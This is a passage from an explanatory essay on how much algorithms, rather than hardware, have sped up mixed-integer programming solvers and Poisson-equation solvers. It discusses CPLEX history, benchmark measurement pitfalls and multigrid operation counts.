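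The size of the tree depends heavily on which variable the solver splits on. *Progress in Academic Computational Integer Programming* (Koch, Martin and Pfetsch, 2016) reports that the obvious rule of picking the variable furthest from a whole number does no better in experiments than a random choice. Strong branching, a method from the 1990s, tries out the split on several variables and picks the one that raises the bounds most. It produces small trees but takes a lot of time. Pseudocosts, an idea from the 1970s, use earlier splits on the same variable to estimate the rise. They take little time to compute, but at the top of the tree, where the choice matters most, there are no earlier splits to use. Reliability branching (2005) combines the two, using strong branching on a variable until its pseudocost is based on enough splits.

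Bixby traces the first commercial use of branch and bound to LP/90/94, a code for the IBM 7094 computer that Martin Beale and R. E. Small began converting to integer problems around 1964. They followed Land and Doig's approach, with the two-way split Dakin had proposed. The machine had only tape storage, so the code had to follow each branch to the bottom before backing up to try another. Even so, the UK National Coal Board used it to choose which mines to close. The codes of the 1970s could pick nodes in a better order and used pseudocosts.

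### Cutting planes, presolve and heuristics

A cutting plane is an extra constraint that every whole-number plan satisfies but the fractional optimum violates. In the delivery problem, adding twice the chilled requirement to the dry one gives

2(2x + y) + (x + 3y) ≥ 2 × 6 + 9, or 5x + 5y ≥ 21.

Dividing by 5 gives x + y ≥ 4.2. The number of vehicles must be whole, so the firm needs at least five, and the solver can add x + y ≥ 5. The fractional optimum uses 4.2 vehicles, so the new constraint excludes it. Solving the LP again gives three vans and two lorries at €1,600, so this one cut makes branching unnecessary. Larger problems usually need many cuts and some branching, a combination called branch and cut.

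Ralph Gomory published a general method for deriving cuts in 1958 and extended it to mixed-integer problems in 1960. Other cuts use a particular structure in the problem. For example, if three crates weigh 5, 6 and 7 tonnes and a lorry can carry 10, no two of them fit together. An LP would load the first crate and five-sixths of the second, but a clique cut limits the total to one crate.

Presolve also tightens the relaxation. Suppose the firm owns nine vans and must rent a depot for €1,000 if it uses any of them. Let z be 1 if it rents the depot and 0 if not. A modeller might link z to the number of vans used, x, with the constraint x ≤ 1,000z, where 1,000 is a safely large number. In the relaxation, a plan with 1.8 vans can then have z = 0.0018 and a rent of €1.80. Presolve can combine this constraint with x ≤ 9 to get x ≤ 9z, which raises z to 0.2 and the rent to €200. The same whole-number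 plans are still allowed, but the bound is closer to the true cost, so the solver can discard more of the tree.

Heuristics look for good plans early, because finding a cheap plan lets the solver discard more nodes. Rounding up 1.8 vans and 2.4 lorries gives a €1,900 plan before any branching, which is enough to rule out the part with at most one van. Another heuristic, RINS, compares the best plan so far with the LP optimum, fixes the variables on which they agree, and solves the much smaller MIP that is left. Huang and colleagues add that many users only need a good plan, since proving it optimal may take too long.

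Some of the instances that Koch and colleagues printed show how much fewer nodes can matter. The speedups below include a hardware factor of about 20:

| Instance | Nodes, solvers of about 2001 | Nodes, solvers of 2020 | Total speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| neos1171737 | 28,354 | 1 | 43,725 |
| bell5 | 687,056 | 915 | 13,700 |
| cap6000 | 16,768 | 1 | 2,680 |
| qiu | 36,452 | 4,434 | 935 |
| air05 | 1,961 | 2,189 | 209 |
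| mas76 | 467,454 | 192,719 | 57 |

On air05, solvers became about ten times faster than the hardware alone would explain, even though the search tree did not shrink. Faster work at each node therefore also contributed. Of the 339 MIP instances in the study, the number solved at the root node rose from two with the old solvers to 25 with the new ones.

### CPLEX 6.5

Most of these ideas existed long before commercial solvers used them. From the mid-1960s to the late 1990s, mathematicians steadily published work on cuts and related theory, and some showed that it worked in practice. In 1983 Crowder, Johnson and Padberg added cuts and presolve to IBM's MPSX/370 and solved real problems that had looked intractable. In 1987 Van Roy and Wolsey did much the same with another commercial code, SCICONIC. But according to Bixby, commercial codes became faster only because machines and LP algorithms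 improved. Their integer programming methods remained largely those of the 1970s.

Bixby blames the stagnation in integer programming on the success and dominance of the 1970s codes, but there were other obstacles. Koch, Martin and Pfetsch recall that developers did not expect general cuts such as Gomory's to be useful in practice until Egon Balas and colleagues revived them in the 1990s. Researchers typically wrote a separate program for each type of problem, and these specialized programs beat the general solvers. The commercial codes were also closed systems that researchers could not easily build into their own programs. CPLEX changed this by offering its LP solver as a library that other programs could call. MINTO, a research code that Georgia Tech released around 1991, was the first general solver to use cuts systematically, but few people used it for applications.

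In 1998 the CPLEX developers set out to put as many of the published ideas as possible into version 6.5, which Bixby called "mining the literature". The new version was more than ten times as fast as version 6.0 on his test models, the largest gain between consecutive releases from 1991 to 2007. The next largest, a factor of nearly 5.5 for version 3.0, came because the dual simplex method had matured. Version 6.0 had brought almost no improvement. Bixby says 6.5 was arguably the first solver that could handle a significant share of difficult real-world MIPs with its default settings.

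Some of the most useful ideas were among the oldest. Huang and colleagues describe an experiment in which Bixby and Rothberg switched off one type of cut at a time. Performance fell most without Gomory's mixed-integer cuts, which were almost forty years old when CPLEX 6.5 came out.

A yearly record of CPLEX's speed therefore shows when its developers adopted ideas, not when researchers had them. About thirty years of theory appear in the record as a tenfold speedup in a single release, version 6.5, and a forecast based on the releases just before it would have missed that jump. The same ideas could not produce a second such jump.

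### Factors of 29,000 and 68 from the same releases

In late 2007 Bixby recompiled twelve CPLEX releases, from version 1.2 of 1991 to version 11, and ran each on the same 1,892 models on identical machines, with a time limit of 30,000 seconds (about 8.3 hours). For each pair of consecutive releases, he took the models that at least one of the two had solved, counted each failure as taking the full 30,000 seconds, and computed the geometric mean of the time ratios. Multiplying the eleven means gave a total speedup of more than 29,000 times, or about 90 per cent a year.

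Andrea Lodi compared CPLEX version 1.2 with version 11.0 in a 2010 survey. Koch and colleagues report that he found a geometric mean speedup of 67.9 on 1,734 models, or about 30 per cent a year. He also found that version 1.2 solved 15.0 per cent of 1,852 models within 30,000 seconds, while version 11.0 solved 67.1 per cent on the same hardware.

A small example shows how the two methods can differ so much. Suppose the time limit is 1,000 seconds and three versions of a solver have these times:

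| Model | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 100 s | 1 s | 1 s |
| Y | Unsolved | Unsolved | 10 s |

Neither version 1 nor version 2 solves Y, so the comparison between them uses only X and gives a speedup of 100. From version 2 to version 3, the ratio is 1 for X and 1,000/10 = 100 for Y, and the geometric mean is 10. Chaining the two comparisons gives a speedup of 100 × 10 = 1,000. Comparing version 1 directly with version 3 gives a ratio of 100 for both models, so the speedup is 100.

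The whole difference comes from leaving Y out of the first comparison. If Y had been included with a ratio of 1, each step would have given a speedup of 10, and the chained result would have matched the direct comparison. Leaving Y out in effect means assuming that version 2 sped up Y as much as it sped up X, although nobody observed any gain on Y.

The direct figure could also be wrong, because version 1 might have needed far more than 1,000 seconds for Y. If it needed just over 1,000, the true mean speedup is close to 100. If it needed 100,000, Y became 10,000 times faster, and the true mean is √(100 × 10,000) = 1,000, which happens to match the chained figure. If it needed even longer, both figures are too low.

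In the real tests, version 1.2 solved only about one model in seven. The early links of Bixby's chain therefore depend on the minority of models that could already be solved, and multiplying the links applies those gains to models that no release solved until years later. Lodi's figure is too low because about half of his models went from unsolved to solved, and the time limit caps the measured speedup on each. A model that version 11 solved in 300 seconds, for example, can count as a speedup of at most 100. The direct comparison gives a lower bound for its test set, whereas the chained figure could be too high or too low. For a forecaster, Lodi's 67.9 with his counts of solved models is the safer summary.

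Chained figures have nevertheless spread more widely, including the software factor of 580,000 in *Best Subset Selection via a Modern Optimization Lens*. Hans Mittelmann, a mathematician at Arizona State University who has run public solver comparisons since the late 1990s, states on his slides that the historic speedup for MIPs is a factor of a trillion, but *Benchmarking Optimization Software* (Mittelmann, 2019) gives no derivation. If software contributed Lodi's factor, machines would have had to become about 15 billion times faster to produce that total.

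### Other periods and other tests

Later comparisons cover different releases and mostly give lower rates:

| Study | Releases | Models | Algorithmic speedup | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bixby, chained | CPLEX 1.2–11, 1991–2007 | 1,892 | over 29,000 | 90% |
| Lodi, direct | CPLEX 1.2–11, 1991–2007 | 1,734 | 67.9 | 30% |
| Bixby and four co-authors | CPLEX 5.0–8.0, 1997–2002 | 758 | 12 | 64% |
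| Achterberg and Wunderling | CPLEX 8.0–12.5, 2002–2012 | 2,928 | 4.71 | 17% |
| Bixby | Gurobi 1.0–5.0, 2009–2012 | Gurobi's own tests | 16.2 | 153% |
| Koch and colleagues | Best of several solvers, 2001–2020 | 105 | 50 | 22% |

The rate from 1997 to 2002 is high because that period includes CPLEX 6.5. For later years, the study by Koch and colleagues and the one by Achterberg and Wunderling both give roughly 20 per cent a year. In the two CPLEX studies that start from versions 5.0 and 8.0, hard models gained far more than the average. According to Koch and colleagues, models that had taken the 1997 release more than 27 hours were solved 528 times faster by 2002, and those that were hard for version 8.0 were solved up to 78.6 times faster by 2012. The average speedup of 4.71 is also too low, because version 8.0 reached the 10,000-second limit on 732 models and version 12.5 on only 87.

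Gurobi's factor of 16.2 is hard to reconcile with the other measurements. Bixby writes that Gurobi 1.0 roughly matched CPLEX 11.0 in Mittelmann's tests of 2009. In August 2012, Mittelmann found Gurobi 5.0 to be 1.26 times as fast as CPLEX 12.4 on a single processor core. If Gurobi had become 16.2 times faster between those versions, CPLEX would have become about 13 times faster over the same years. Yet Achterberg and Wunderling measured a factor of only 4.71 for CPLEX over the whole decade. Different models and time limits could explain some of the discrepancy, but a factor of 16.2 probably doesn't hold for MIPs in general.

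Koch, Martin and Pfetsch tried to measure progress in academic software, starting from SIP, a solver that Martin had written in the 1990s. The original Sun computer still existed, but it had no compiler, and all licences for the CPLEX 5.0 library inside SIP had expired. Tobias Achterberg, then at IBM, recompiled the code on a modern machine. The recompiled solver visited the same number of nodes as in 1998 on 56 of the 59 instances and crashed on one of the other three.

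They then estimated progress from SIP in 1998 to Gurobi in 2012 by multiplying four factors: 5 for replacing SIP with its successor SCIP, 3.5 for replacing SCIP with Gurobi, 30 for the faster machine and 3 for running on several cores. The product is about 1,600, or 63 per cent a year. The two software factors alone multiply to 17.5, or about 21 per cent a year. They call the estimate a lower bound because the time limit lowered the factor of 5.

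### Time limits and penalties

The same comparison of SCIP versions shows how strongly a time limit can compress a measured speedup. Version 3.0 solved 65 of the 87 test instances and version 0.7 solved only 23, but version 3.0 was measured as only four times as fast. Under the limit used, even a solver that failed on every instance would have appeared only about five times slower than version 3.0, so a factor of four was close to the largest possible result.

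Restricting the test to instances that both solvers finish avoids the limit but favours the weaker solver. Koch, Martin and Pfetsch imagine a program that only checks whether setting every variable to zero solves the problem. No other solver can beat it on the few instances where that works, so it would look at least as good as any other solver in a comparison on jointly solved instances.

Some testers count each failure as a multiple of the limit. In a "par10" score, for example, a failure with a one-hour limit counts as ten hours. Koch and colleagues applied several such penalties to the 240 benchmark instances of MIPLIB 2017, the latest edition of the standard public collection of MIPs. The solvers were the same throughout:

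| Time limit | Failure counts as the limit | 10 times the limit | 100 times the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 37 | 226 | 1,374 |
| 24 hours | 335 | 1,647 | 8,125 |

A factor of 37 over twenty years is 20 per cent a year, and a factor of 8,125 is 57 per cent. The penalty alone accounts for most of the increase. If the old solvers fail on 70 per cent of instances and the new ones on none, each tenfold increase in the penalty multiplies the geometric mean by 10^0.7, or about 5. The result then depends mainly on how many instances the old solvers failed to solve and on the penalty, which the tester chose arbitrarily.

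This is why Koch and colleagues' 50-fold average excludes the 149 instances that only the new solvers could finish. (One passage of their paper gives 156, but 149 fits the 62 per cent they report.) All the leading new solvers succeeded on 105 of the 149, and the fastest took less than ten minutes on 123. Most of these problems had therefore gone from unsolvable in practice to routine, which the 50-fold average does not measure.

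Commercial developers and Mittelmann reduce the weight of very short times by using a shifted geometric mean, which adds a constant s to each time before averaging and subtracts it afterwards:

((c₁ + s)(c₂ + s) … (c_N + s))^(1/N) − s

Here c₁ to c_N are the running times on N instances, and the shift s is typically 10 seconds. With this shift, cutting a running time from two seconds to one counts as a speedup of 12/11, or about 1.09, while cutting it from two hours to one still counts as a speedup of almost exactly 2.

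Solving times for individual instances are unstable, even when the average is good. Reordering a model's constraints and variables leaves the mathematics unchanged, but it can greatly change how the solver searches. Koch and colleagues ran ten random reorderings of each instance and scored how much the number of nodes varied. The average score fell from 0.138 for the old solvers to 0.070 for the new ones on one core, though on eight cores it was 0.114. So newer solvers are also more predictable, an improvement that speedup figures don't measure. Testers need several hundred instances to detect small gains reliably, many more than most older papers used.

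### Tuning to public instances

The choice of instances can matter as much as the choice of average. In autumn 2018 Gurobi advertised that its solver was 2.69 times as fast as CPLEX and 5.51 times as fast as Xpress on MIPLIB 2017. It attributed the experiment to Mittelmann, but its own staff had selected 99 of the 240 instances. In Mittelmann's results on the full set, Gurobi was 1.48 times as fast as CPLEX and 2.01 times as fast as Xpress. Gurobi retracted its claims and apologized, but IBM and FICO, which own CPLEX and Xpress, had him remove their results from his benchmarks. He also removed Gurobi's, which later returned.

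Claims like these are easy to produce because solvers' relative speeds vary so much from one instance to another. When an earlier edition of MIPLIB appeared in 2010, the three leading commercial solvers had almost the same average time, but on individual instances the fastest could be 1,000 times as fast as the slowest. Someone could make any of the three look far superior by selecting the right instances.

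Developers also tune their solvers to do well on public instances. A solver from 2020 has had years of tuning on MIPLIB, whereas one from 2001 could not have been tuned to a collection that appeared in 2017. Koch and colleagues say this tuning clearly benefits the new solvers and may lead to overestimating progress. Koch, Martin and Pfetsch call the progress visible in MIPLIB "probably overstated", but neither group measured by how much.

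Hidden test instances are one way to check whether solvers have been tuned to a public benchmark. Mittelmann's LP benchmark contains 49 public instances and 16 hidden ones. *Latest Progress in Optimization Software* (Mittelmann, 2025) compares results on the public instances with results on the full set. One solver, XOPT, took 4.15 times as long as the fastest on the public instances and 6.63 times as long on all 65, so it must have been well over ten times slower on the hidden ones. The ratio for the open-source solver HiGHS hardly changed, from 17.0 to 17.1. Tuning would explain XOPT's decline, but the hidden instances may also be of a kind that doesn't suit it.

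Mittelmann tests MIP solvers on public instances whose rows and columns he has reordered at random. In October 2025, OptVerse, a Huawei solver that he describes as "the AI code", came first, ahead of COPT from Cardinal Operations. Mittelmann (2026), in *Benchmarking Optimization Software*, reports that when he reran the test with a new random order, OptVerse took 1.72 times as long as COPT and solved 210 instances instead of 218.

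Since the new order changed nothing mathematically, OptVerse may have been fitted too closely to the old one. But the second run also used new versions of both solvers, so it is not certain that the new order caused the result. Mittelmann worries that machine learning will make this kind of over-tuning more common. He expects a new edition of MIPLIB soon and asks on his slides whether it will be "AI-proof".

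Test collections can also understate progress. Koch and colleagues point out that people write models they expect current solvers to handle, so collections contain few of the models users would have written with better solvers.

### Fewer models for each new idea

It is hard to say how much each method contributed to the gains since 2001, because vendors don't publish everything they add and the methods interact. When one presolve step removes variables, another may be able to remove more, so two methods together can achieve more than the sum of their separate gains. If a tester switches one method off, others often make up for part of the loss, which makes the method look less useful than it is.

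Koch and colleagues observe that each new idea helps a smaller subset of instances than earlier ones did. Many recent additions either exploit a special structure or correct a weakness on one class of problems. Koch and colleagues still found significant improvements in every release.

The history of MIPLIB 2003 fits this description. Of its 60 instances, 35 were unsolved when it appeared, 21 a year later and 7 by 2007. By 2012 the number had fallen only to 4. The 2022 study by Koch and colleagues lists five as unsolved despite substantial effort. The extra one may reflect differences in how people classify a few instances. One of the five is dano3mip, on which SIP was still at the first node when its hour ran out in 1998. But any fixed collection will show this slowdown, because the easiest remaining problems tend to be solved first. The 2010 edition started with 134 unsolved instances out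 of 361, and researchers solved 31 of them in the first fifteen months.

Faster hardware helps little with the remaining instances. SIP solved only five more of its 59 test instances on a machine about 30 times as fast as the original. Extra cores let a solver process more nodes at once, but this helps less when the best new algorithms leave fewer nodes to process. Of the 13 instances that took the new solvers longest in the 2022 study, four ran fastest on a single core, because the solvers spent most of their time on one difficult LP at the root. Koch and colleagues remark that hardware and algorithms reinforce each other much less than they used to.

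Solver code has also grown. In 1998 one researcher could write a solver that matched CPLEX, though he used CPLEX to solve the LPs. By 2012 the SCIP software had about 800,000 lines of code, and Koch, Martin and Pfetsch concluded that no single doctoral student could build a competitive solver any more.

Mittelmann's tables give a rough idea of the pace after 2018. On the 240 instances of MIPLIB 2017, Gurobi's shifted mean time fell from 207 seconds in late 2018 to 81.5 seconds in 2023. That is a speedup of 2.5 times, or about 20 per cent a year, but the 2023 run used a much newer processor, so software alone must have contributed less. The number of instances Gurobi solved within two hours rose from 212 to 227. Because most of the set was already solvable in 2018, the mean time is a poor guide to progress on the hardest instances.

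### Solvers and benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

Much of the recent competition comes from China. Cardinal Operations launched COPT in 2019, Alibaba followed with MindOpt in 2020, and Huawei with OptVerse in 2021. Huang and colleagues report that some of these solvers quickly reached the top of Mittelmann's rankings.

Most of the established vendors have left those rankings. Mittelmann records in *Benchmarks for Optimization Software* that CPLEX and Xpress withdrew in 2018, Gurobi in August 2024 and MindOpt on 24 December 2024. Gurobi explained that many of the test sets were too small by current standards, and that checking solutions and detecting over-tuning took more time than the benchmarks' administrators had. These objections are reasonable, and Gurobi had led the MIP table in 2023, so it is very unlikely to have left because of poor results there. The withdrawals left users without a neutral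 comparison of the best-known products.

COPT is now the leading commercial solver in the public MIP tests. Matt Miltenberger's *Visualizations of Mittelmann benchmarks* shows that, in the results for 30 November 2025, COPT solved 91 per cent of the 240 instances, compared with 65 per cent for HiGHS and 55 per cent for SCIP, the best-known open-source solvers. Choosing the fastest solver for each instance would have raised the total only to 93 per cent. OptVerse does not appear because Mittelmann decided to remove the results of a program that others cannot obtain. After the rerun, COPT solved 219 instances, fewer than the 227 that Gurobi solved on different hardware in 2023.

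A newer benchmark, MIPfeas, tests how quickly solvers find good plans, whether or not they can prove them optimal. The software company GAMS introduced it in March 2026 and has updated it several times since (GAMS, *Expanding the Focus*, 2026). It scores solvers by the primal integral, which adds up over time the gap between the best plan found so far and the best known plan, so a lower value is better. The commercial solvers appear only as a "virtual mean", without individual results.

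In Mittelmann's results, the primal integral of HiGHS was 4.3 times as large as the commercial average, and that of SCIP was 5.7 times as large. The test also includes cuOpt, Nvidia's solver for graphics processors. On an H100 processor, cuOpt found a feasible plan for 225 of 233 instances, almost as many as the commercial average of 227. But it proved only 57 plans optimal, compared with 97 for HiGHS and 180 for the commercial average. Graphics processors already help find feasible plans, but proving optimality still depends mostly on other solvers.

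Parallel search on ordinary processors is also still developing. HiGHS 1.15.1, which GAMS added to the benchmark in September 2026, has a new parallel branch and cut. But when GAMS tested a parallel version of SCIP with its developers, it found that using more than ten workers did not improve results and sometimes made them worse.

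## Equation solvers in physics: gains counted in arithmetic operations

Counting arithmetic operations lets researchers compare equation solvers from different decades without running the old code. The usual test is the Poisson equation, which covers the steady-heat problem described earlier and the electric potential around a set of charges.

In the best-known comparison, the applied mathematician David Keyes and his colleagues calculated that better methods cut the arithmetic needed to solve one physics problem by a factor of 16.8 million between 1947 and 1984. Computers sped up by about the same factor in 36 years. The gain from better methods depends heavily on how fine the grid is and which older method is the baseline.

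### Elimination on a grid

For a metal cube with n grid points along each side, the averaging rule for steady heat gives this equation at each point:

6u − (sum of the six neighbouring temperatures) = h²f

Here u is the temperature at the point, h is the grid spacing and f is the strength of the heat source there. There are n³ equations in n³ unknowns, or 262,144 of each for n = 64.

Gaussian elimination uses one equation to remove an unknown from the others, then repeats this with the next equation. For N equations with no special structure, this takes about ⅔N³ operations, according to the slide *The Importance of Exploiting Mathematical Structure*. For N = 64³, or 262,144, equations, that would be 1.2 × 10¹⁶ operations.

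But most of the coefficients are zero. If we number the points row by row and layer by layer, no point is more than n² places from its neighbours, so all the non-zero coefficients lie in a band around the diagonal of the matrix. Removing one unknown then changes at most about n² equations with n² coefficients each, which takes n⁴ multiplications. With n³ unknowns to remove, banded elimination takes n⁷ multiplications, or 4.4 trillion for n = 64. It also fills the band with non-zero numbers, so the program has to store about n⁵ of them, roughly a billion.

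### Relaxation and conjugate gradients

Iterative methods need far less storage because they start with a guess and improve it. Gauss–Seidel iteration visits each grid point and resets the temperature there to the value that satisfies that point's equation, which is the average of the neighbouring temperatures plus a correction for any heat source. Rice (1976), in *Algorithmic Progress in Solving Partial Differential Equations*, counts six multiplications per grid point in each sweep.

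It takes many sweeps. If the guess is too hot across the whole cube, each point is already fairly close in temperature to its neighbours, so averaging changes little. This error shrinks by only about π²/n² per sweep, or 0.24 per cent for n = 64, so reducing it a thousandfold takes about 2,900 sweeps.

Successive over-relaxation (SOR), which David Young analysed around 1950, moves each value further than Gauss–Seidel would. Suppose a point is at 10 degrees and would satisfy its equation at 12. Gauss–Seidel sets it to 12, while SOR with a factor of 1.9 sets it to 13.8. With the best factor, about 1.91 for n = 64, a broad error shrinks by roughly 9 per cent per sweep, and about 70 sweeps reduce it a thousandfold. The number of sweeps grows as n rather than n², so the total work grows as n⁴. A finer grid is also worth solving more accurately, which adds a factor of log n.

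The conjugate gradient method turns solving the equations into a search for the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function of all n³ temperatures. Each iteration moves in a new direction, chosen so that it doesn't undo the progress of earlier ones. The number of iterations grows with the square root of the condition number, the ratio of the bowl's steepest curvature to its shallowest, so a long, narrow bowl takes more iterations than a round one. For the Poisson problem the condition number grows as n², so the method needs on the order of n iterations, no better than SOR.

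A preconditioner is a rough solver that runs inside every iteration and lowers the condition number. A good one lowers it to the order of n, so the method needs about √n iterations and its total work grows as n³·⁵ log n.

### One multigrid cycle

*Applied Numerical Linear Algebra* points out that no method that only averages neighbouring values can be optimal for this problem. Information travels roughly one grid point per iteration in such a method, so a heat source at one face of the cube takes about n iterations to affect the opposite face. Multigrid avoids this delay by also working on coarser grids, where the opposite face is only a few points away.

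A rod with seven grid points shows how it works. Both ends are at zero and there is no heat source, so the correct temperature is zero everywhere. The equation at each point is 2u − (sum of the two neighbours) = 0. Suppose the current guess is 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2, 1. Every point except the middle one already equals the average of its neighbours, so averaging will remove this error only slowly. A multigrid cycle has five steps:

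1. Smooth the error with a few sweeps of averaging. This works well on jagged errors. If the errors alternate between +1 and −1, moving each point two-thirds of the way to its neighbours' average cuts them to a third of their size in one sweep. The guess here is smooth already, so we can skip this step.
2. Restrict the problem to a coarser grid. The program computes the residual, the amount by which each equation fails to hold. It is 2 × 4 − 3 − 3 = 2 at the middle point and 0 elsewhere. Keeping every second point, and averaging with weights of ¼, ½ and ¼, gives residuals of 0, 1 and 0 at three coarse points.
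3. Solve for the error on the coarse grid. The spacing has doubled, so h² is four times as large and the right-hand sides become 0, 4 and 0. The equations 2a − b = 0, 2b − a − c = 4 and 2c − b = 0 have the solution 2, 4, 2.
4. Interpolate back to the fine grid by filling each gap with the average of the points beside it. This gives 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2, 1, and subtracting it from the guess leaves zero everywhere.
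5. Smooth again, because interpolation usually leaves some jagged error behind.

The correction is exact only because the example is simple. On a real problem, one cycle reduces the error by a roughly constant factor, often about ten, however fine the grid is. The coarse problem in step 3 is usually still large, so the program applies the same cycle to it with an even coarser grid, and repeats this until the grid has only a few points.

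In three dimensions, each grid has an eighth as many points as the next finer one, so the work on all the grids is 1 + 1/8 + 1/64 + …, or 8/7, times the work on the finest. A version called full multigrid starts on the coarsest grid and uses each solution as the first guess for the next finer grid. It needs only a fixed number of cycles on each grid, even though finer grids must be solved more accurately, so the log n factor disappears and the total number of operations is proportional to n³.

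### How the factor of 16.8 million arises

Keyes and his colleagues list four methods. The last column below works out their formulas for n = 64, using logarithms to base 2:

| Method | Date | Operations | For n = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banded elimination | 1947 | n⁷ | 4.4 trillion |
| SOR | 1950 | n⁴ log n | 101 million |
| Conjugate gradients | 1971 | n³·⁵ log n | 12.6 million |
| Full multigrid | 1984 | n³ | 262,144 |

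These formulas match the reasoning above if the conjugate gradient method has a good preconditioner. Without one, its row should read n⁴ log n.

The ratio of the first count to the last is 64⁴, or 16,777,216. This equals 2²⁴, the speedup from 36 years of the usual version of Moore's law, in which machines double in speed every 18 months. The two gains match exactly only because n = 64. Each doubling of n multiplies the algorithmic gain by 16, which is equivalent to another six years of faster machines. With n = 16, the algorithmic gain would match 24 years of Moore's law, and with n = 256 it would match 48.

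Most of the gain also came at the start. Moving from elimination to SOR cuts the count by a factor of about 43,700, and these methods are only three years apart in the table. The remaining factor of 384 took 34 years, an average improvement of about 19 per cent a year.

Even much of the early jump comes from measuring against banded elimination, which was not the fastest method known in 1947 for fine three-dimensional grids. Rice lists Gauss–Seidel iteration among the methods available in 1945. For a grid with 30 points per side, he puts Gauss–Seidel at 437 million multiplications, or 1.2 hours on a typical large computer of 1975, and banded elimination at 22 billion, or 2.5 days.

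The formulas in the table also leave out constant factors. Rice's counts are n⁷ for banded elimination and 18n⁵ for Gauss–Seidel. For multigrid, suppose that one cycle takes as much work as six sweeps on the finest grid, at seven multiplications per point, plus the extra seventh for the coarser grids. That is 48 multiplications per point. Three cycles, enough for a thousandfold reduction in error, take 144n³. The gain then looks very different:

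| n | n⁷/n³ | Banded elimination to multigrid, with constants | Gauss–Seidel to multigrid, with constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 65,536 | 455 | 32 |
| 64 | 16.8 million | 117,000 | 512 |
| 256 | 4.3 billion | 30 million | 8,192 |

At n = 64, the speedup falls from 16.8 million to about 500 once we include the constants and start from the better old method. Even 500 is probably too high, because Rice assumed roughly four times as many Gauss–Seidel sweeps as the convergence theory predicts. The gain in the last column still grows as n², so users with very fine grids did see very large speedups. This only happened later, because no computer of the late 1940s could have stored even the 262,144 temperatures on the n = 64 grid.

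The table also omits the fast Fourier transform, which solves this problem directly by writing the solution as a sum of waves. Rice dates that method to 1965 and estimates that it takes 7n³ log₂ n multiplications. For n = 64 this is 42 per point, fewer than the 144 assumed here for multigrid. Most of the progress on the problem in the table had therefore happened by 1965. But multigrid also works when the material varies from place to place or the boundary is curved, where the Fourier method generally fails. Researchers still compete over constant factors. Ruede (2025) opens *Solvers for Extreme Scale Computing* by asking which solver for Poisson's equation is the fastest.

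### The same accuracy on a smaller grid

Keyes and his colleagues held the grid fixed and changed the solver. Rice fixed the accuracy at 0.1 per cent and let the grid change too. A program that uses a more accurate formula at each point can reach the same accuracy with fewer points. Rice assumed 30 points per side with the standard formula and 8 with a higher-order one.

His gain for the three-dimensional Poisson problem from 1945 to 1975 is a factor of 53,000, or about 44 per cent a year. With the standard formula, Gauss–Seidel took 437 million multiplications, and the most efficient later method in his table took 628,000 on a grid of about the same size, a factor of roughly 700. A tensor-product method with the higher-order formula needed only 8,200 multiplications on its much smaller grid, a further factor of about 77. Better solvers thus contributed more, but a good part of the progress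 came from reducing the number of unknowns.

Rice had analysed that last method only in theory, and using the small grid depends on the solution being smooth, with few oscillations. In two dimensions the gain was only about 800-fold, or 25 per cent a year.

For a more general equation with varying coefficients and curved boundaries, he estimated a 12-billion-fold gain in three dimensions. Nearly all of it comes from a better approximation at the boundary. He assumed that programs in 1945 would have used a crude one that needs 800 points per side, while the better one needs 30. Elimination takes on the order of n⁷ operations for n points per side, so this change alone reduces the work by a factor of (800/30)⁷, or 9.6 billion, before counting the extra work of setting up the better equations.

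Rice admits that the better techniques were "latent in 1945" and that most of the steps in this history are hypothetical. He also reports that many practitioners doubted whether the more accurate formulas helped on complex problems. The 12 billion figure is therefore a poor measure of what users gained, though it shows how much changing the approximation can save.

Rice's list of old methods includes Cramer's rule, a textbook formula that would take about 10¹⁸⁹⁰⁰ years to solve the three-dimensional Poisson problem. A speedup measured from that baseline would be meaningless. Rice instead measured each speedup from the fastest method of 1945.

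### Effective speed in fusion simulation

Complete simulations are harder to compare than test problems because several things improve at once. The U.S. Department of Energy's *A Science-Based Case for Large-Scale Simulation* (2004) includes a chart of the "effective speed" of magnetic fusion simulations over about thirty years. One line shows hardware speed, and the others add software gains, expressed as equivalent hardware speed. Grace reads the chart as showing that software contributed about as much as hardware.

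The chapter doesn't explain how it converts software gains into effective speed, and neither does its earlier version, Jardin (2003), in *Plasma Science Contribution to the SCaLeS Report*. The natural way is to multiply the machine's speed by the factor by which the new method reduces the number of operations. For example, if a code runs at one billion operations per second and needs a hundredth as many operations as its predecessor, its effective speed is 100 billion operations per second.

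The conversion matters because the chapter credits advances in problem formulation as well as in algorithms. *Towards Comprehensive Simulation of Fusion Plasmas* (Jardin, 2005) describes codes that average over the rapid circling of particles around magnetic field lines, which reduces the problem from six dimensions to five. With 100 grid points in each dimension, such a code computes a hundredth as many points, but it solves simplified equations. This counts as a hundredfold speedup only if the user didn't need the detail that the averaging removes.

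Better Poisson-type solvers matter for fusion. Jardin reports that codes simulating instabilities across a whole fusion device spend most of their running time solving elliptic equations, the class that includes Poisson's. But the gains in working codes were much smaller than the test problem suggests. Dalton Schnack of General Atomics, whose group ran the fusion code NIMROD, said that a solver by Xiaoye Li gave a speedup equivalent to three to five years of hardware improvement. At one doubling every 18 months, that is a factor of 4 to 10. Li had written the first version as a graduate student, but Schnack's team didn't know about it until other researchers recommended it. The developers of another fusion code, M3D, solved their linear systems two to three times faster after combining two solver libraries.

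Grace warns that the report's examples were probably selected to show progress, since the report was written to argue for support. Its executive summary calls for major new investment in simulation, and Jardin's version of the plasma chapter estimates that a fusion modelling project would need about $20 million a year in new funding. This is a reason to treat the chart as showing a fast-improving field rather than a typical one, though it doesn't make the chart wrong.

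Grace also quotes a more extreme example from the report, simulations of model magnets called spin systems. Between 1970 and 1995, faster computers made these simulations a thousand times faster, and better theory and algorithms contributed a further factor of ten million. These gains equal about 32 and 91 per cent a year, respectively. If the fusion chart and the spin systems are both favourable cases, typical simulations probably gained less from software than either.

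### After an optimal method

The number of operations multigrid needs is proportional to the number of unknowns, and no solver that returns every unknown can scale better. As noted in the U.S. Department of Energy report, even printing the answer takes work that grows at this rate. On a fixed grid, later methods can only reduce the constant, so they cannot repeat the improvement from n⁷ to n³. If multigrid takes 144 multiplications per point, a method that took 10 would reduce the work about 14-fold at every n.

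Rice expected this limit in 1976. He predicted that the three-dimensional problem would soon take 2,500 to 4,000 multiplications on his grid of 512 points, or 5 to 8 per point, and thought the count probably could not go much lower. His list did not include multigrid, although R. P. Fedorenko had described the idea in the early 1960s.

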